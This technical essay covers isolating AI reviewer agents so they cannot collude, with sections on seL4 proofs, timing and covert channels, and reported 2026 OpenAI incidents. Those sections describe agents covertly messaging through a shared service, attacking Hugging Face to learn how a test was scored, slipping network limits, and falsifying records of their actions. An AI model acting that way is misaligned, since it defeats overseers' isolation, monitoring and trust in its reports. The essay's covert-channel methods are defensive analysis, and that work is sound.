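seL4 can divide a machine into *partitions*, each with its own programs and memory. Before the system starts, the operator chooses which partitions may send information to which. The theorem compares two states of the machine that look alike to B, to the scheduler and to every partition that may send to B, directly or through others. It guarantees that the two states will go on looking alike to B as the machine runs. This is a variant of intransitive noninterference, so the policy can include a coordinator between A and B.

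A partition can hold a complete copy of Linux and its applications, so each reviewer could work in an ordinary environment. In their threat model, Murray and colleagues assume that all the software in the partitions is malicious, acts in concert, and knows the code and configuration of the whole system. The theorem would therefore hold whatever plan A and B agreed on beforehand.

Earlier kernel proofs covered a handwritten model of the kernel, so a programming mistake could cause a leak that the proof didn't address. The seL4 proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. A previous project had spent about 25 person-years proving that this code does only what an abstract specification permits. Murray and colleagues used unwinding conditions to prove noninterference for the specification, then showed that the code inherits the property.

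Code can leak secrets through choices that its specification leaves open, so Murray and colleagues used a definition that forbids open choices whose outcome is visible to a partition. Rewriting the specification to satisfy this definition took about 23 of the project's 51 person-months. A computer checked the 27,756-line information-flow proof.

Apart from a new scheduler, the proof required no changes to the kernel's code. But it exposed features that could leak information between partitions, including some that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears. If partitions A and B share an object, the effect of B deleting its reference depends on whether A still has one. Storing a spare copy of every such reference where no partition can reach it prevents this, because B's reference is then never the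 last.

If a message's sender has to wait until the receiver is ready, the receiver can send information back by making the sender wait. For one-way communication between partitions, seL4 offers shared memory that only one side can write to, and notifications that never make the sender wait.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, 450 lines of assembly code and the code that starts the machine all work correctly. Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a later proof that the kernel's binary, which the processor runs, matches the meaning of the C code, so the operator no longer has to trust the compiler for that part of the system.

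The operator also has to set up the machine as the theorem requires. It must have a single processor, devices must not interrupt partitions or write directly to memory, and partitions must not be able to communicate through external devices.

These conditions limit how much of an AI agent the proof could cover. The operator could put A's command line and files in one partition and B's in another. But language models usually run on specialized processors that do write directly to memory, often in servers that handle requests from many instances at once. The theorem would then cover the reviewers' sandboxes but not the servers that generate their text. If A's requests slowed a shared server, B might notice, even though the theorem still held for seL4.

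The proof also doesn't cover most timing effects. Partitions take turns of fixed length in a fixed order, so A can't change how much time B gets by doing more work. However, the formal model includes only the timer's ticks, not how long anything takes between them. In the 2013 version, a partition could run slightly past the end of its turn and delay the next one. Partitions also shared the processor's caches. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out such channels on modern commodity hardware, so the operator should reduce their capacity to suit the risk.

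### Reducing timing channels

A *cache* is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. If A's data push B's out of the cache, B's next reads take longer. In *Time Protection* (2019), Ge, Yarom and colleagues argue that operating systems should prevent effects like this as systematically as they stop one program from reading another's memory. Ge and colleagues built their design into seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors.

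When processor cores share a cache, the operating system can divide it by controlling which areas of memory each partition uses, a technique called *cache colouring*. A's data then never displace B's, but each partition has less cache and may run more slowly.

When programs take turns on the same core, the system can instead *flush* (clear) the core's own caches between turns. A flush may take longer if A has left more data behind, so the system must also wait until a fixed time before it starts B. For example, if a turn lasts 10 milliseconds and flushing and waiting take 0.1 milliseconds, the machine loses about 1% of its time.

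Software can divide or flush only what the hardware lets it control, and *Time protection* identifies areas where hardware makers would have to help. One remaining gap is the memory connection shared by programs running at the same time on different cores. A willing sender could signal through it by generating heavy traffic that slows the other program. This matters more for collusion than for ordinary spying, because the shared connection generally reveals no data about a program that isn't trying to communicate. As of 2020, existing hardware offered no effective defence, though an operator could avoid the problem by never running A and B at the same time on one machine. Time protection was still experimental in April 2024 and not part of seL4's main version.

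Askarov, Zhang and Myers introduced another technique, *predictive mitigation*, in 2010. A program called a mitigator holds A's outputs and releases them on a schedule set in advance. As long as A has an output ready at each release time, the release times carry no information. If A misses one, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

In a simple version, the mitigator starts with one release per second and doubles the interval after each miss. The release times then tell B only when the misses happened. The first miss takes at least 1 second, the second at least 2 more and the third at least 4 more, so *n* misses take at least 2ⁿ − 1 seconds. In *T* seconds there can be at most log₂(*T* + 1) misses, and each can happen at no more than *T* different times. Counting the possible patterns gives a limit on the leak through timing:

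bits leaked in *T* seconds ≤ (log₂(*T* + 1))²

The limit is about 269 bits for a day and 620 for a year. A channel that carried one bit per second would leak 86,400 bits in a day.

The technique gives less protection against short messages, because the limit for the first minute is 35 bits, more than A would need to point B to a particular software change. The delays also affect honest work. After ten misses, releases are about 17 minutes apart, so A could slow the whole review process by missing release times on purpose. The mitigator controls only the outputs that pass through it, so if A's tests slow a server that B also uses, B can observe the delay directly.

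A simpler approach is to give each reviewer its own physical machine. A and B then share no processor, cache or connection to memory, so the operator doesn't have to work out how those parts behave. This usually costs more, because spare capacity on A's machine can't serve B. The reviewers may still share a network, the coordinator and any service that both machines use.

### A shared service in July 2026

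In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated through a shared internal service that supplied them with software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills, and those that began communicating were usually stuck on impossible tasks. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

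Some of these agents teamed up with exact duplicates that had the same task. Others agreed to experiments that could make them fail their own task but would give the other agents information. Like the prisoner's dilemma results, this is evidence against relying on one copy to expose another to improve its own score.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first message between agents to May 12 and says that an internal team saw agents exchanging messages later that month. On June 27, staff investigating an alert found the message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the communication was. Agents had written many of the messages in plain text, so the communication stayed hidden from these leaders mainly because warnings didn't reach the right people or lead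 to action.

The service broke down on July 4, and OpenAI rebuilt it. Staff removed a login that many agents had shared, blocked known weaknesses and restricted the requests agents could make. Within three days of the rebuild, agents were using the service to communicate again.

### Tests on shared hardware in October 2026

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) reports that agents in separate virtual machines exchanged test data through the hardware they shared. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and several can run on one physical machine. The agents belonged to a *red team*, which attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

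These tests provide little evidence about whether agents would communicate without being asked. According to an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), the researchers told the agents to communicate. In most tests, they also pointed the agents to a particular kind of channel or supplied a code for the messages. In one test, they gave only a broad list of weaknesses, and the agents worked out the rest themselves.

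Most of the channels were slow and difficult to use, but even a slow channel would let two reviewers agree on a single verdict.

### Why neither case refutes a theorem

OpenAI doesn't mention a noninterference proof for either environment in its accounts. Both cases involve shared resources that the isolation didn't cover, and neither shows that a proof was wrong.

Rushby's check on storage locations would have exposed the problem in July, because the package service was a location that many agents could both change and read. The early repairs closed particular routes into the service, but many agents could still change and read it.

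A verified kernel alone would not have prevented the messages. If each agent had run on a separate seL4 machine with a network connection to the package service, the agents could still have exchanged messages while every kernel worked exactly as proved, because the theorem assumes that partitions can't communicate through external devices. The channels in the October tests relied largely on timing, which the theorem also doesn't cover.

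A proof for the whole system would have to cover the service, the network and the hardware as well as the sandboxes. It would also have to verify the service's code as well as its intended design, because agents found previously unknown flaws in the code. The seL4 project needed a lot of effort to verify fewer than 9,000 lines, and a package service and its supporting software may be far larger.

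The operator can reduce what has to be proved by removing shared services first. If both reviewers need only a fixed set of tools, each can have its own copy from the start, so the proof doesn't have to cover a package service.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI made larger changes after the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report says high-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that this code can still reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks.

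Removing shared services directly reduces communication between instances. Most of the other changes are mainly meant to keep agents away from the internet and OpenAI's internal systems. Virtual machines protect the physical machine from the agent's code, but they don't necessarily give each agent its own hardware, as the October tests showed.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that these upgrades proved insufficient in September. During an ordinary search task, a model got past the network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to 虎嗅网's *Agent是关不住的* (2026), staff stopped the activity about two and a half hours after confirming the alert. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluation and other tool-enabled use of its strongest models for 11 days.

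OpenAI has since banned access to the live internet during frontier training. Its models now practise searching on an offline collection of web pages. This could also help keep instances apart if the collection never changes, because A could not alter the pages B finds. A's actions would also have to have no effect on how the search system works. If it ranked pages by how often agents opened them, for example, A's reading could affect B's results.

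### Read-only stores and one-way links

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, suggested a simpler way to supply packages. He told The Stack that agents should request packages from people or other agents outside the sandbox, who would put them in a read-only location. Agents inside the sandbox could then not leave files there for each other.

Even a read-only store can carry information between agents if its contents depend on what they request. Suppose agent A can request any combination of 20 harmless packages and agent B can see which ones appear. A can then choose among 2²⁰ combinations, enough to send B 20 bits without writing to the store. The operator can prevent this by choosing all the packages before the agents start, or by giving each agent a separate store that the other can't see.

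Keirstead also pointed out that high-security tests commonly use a *hardware data diode*, a link that can physically carry data in only one direction. An inward diode could bring software into a sandbox without letting anything out by the same route. If such a diode had been the agents' only connection to the outside in July, they could not have reached Hugging Face. They could still have sent one another messages, because the senders and readers were all inside the environment.

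Giving each of the two reviewers its own pair of one-way links could separate them. The coordinator would send software changes to A through one link and receive A's verdicts through the other, and B's pair would work the same way. Neither reviewer could use these links to reach the other directly. But if the coordinator waited for both verdicts before sending the next change, it would create a timing channel, because A could delay B's next task by working slowly. Sending changes on a fixed timetable would avoid this.

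The receiver on these links can't confirm that a message arrived, because a confirmation would have to travel in the opposite direction, so the sender may have to repeat every message in case one gets lost. The links also don't stop signals in a report that the coordinator forwards in a second round of review.

### Whether security controls are enough

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) argues that preventing similar incidents will require *alignment*, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, as well as security measures. The company now describes monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) also warns that a virtual machine alone may not contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

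The July message board is weaker evidence for this view than it appears, because a package store that agents couldn't influence would have blocked that channel regardless of the agents' goals. Nobody had built the store that way, even after the first warnings. OpenAI also notes that people can accidentally reopen gaps when they change a system, so operators have to keep checking a boundary after it passes its first tests.

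Evidence from training gives a better reason to work on the models as well. OpenAI found that serious unauthorized communication became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The company believes the behaviour developed from training in which agents used an approved tool to work together. If so, two copies of a model trained to collaborate may look for ways to contact each other even when an operator runs them as independent reviewers.

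Better instructions and surrounding software can reduce such behaviour. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran the cybersecurity test with the system prompt and software from its products, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by more than a factor of 100. These experiments measured attacks on infrastructure, not communication between instances. They also describe average behaviour in the runs OpenAI tried, while a noninterference proof covers every command an agent could issue.

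Even a hundredfold reduction in the number of agents that attack may not be enough when instances can share what they learn. If 1,000 agents would otherwise have attacked something, 10 still would, and one of them could tell other agents how. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the Hugging Face attack quickly joined it. Agents recognized that the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their peers. Isolation limits this spread even if it doesn't stop the first agent.

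Monitoring might have stopped the attack earlier. OpenAI says the system it now uses, which reads models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. But the July agents often stated their plans in their reasoning, and a monitor may do worse with agents that don't.

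Monitors also need records that agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found false records of some actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, although all the cases were small. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors use.

OpenAI therefore recommends several overlapping controls that work independently. If three controls each fail to stop 10% of attempts, and their failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts get past all three. But if 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. That chance could be lower if copies of the same model all try the same thing, and would be higher if the controls share a weakness.

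OpenAI's testing of its controls could introduce such a weakness. The company increasingly uses its own models to look for gaps in its isolation, and a model could deliberately leave a channel out of its findings to keep it open. Using people or another company's models for some of the tests would make that less likely.
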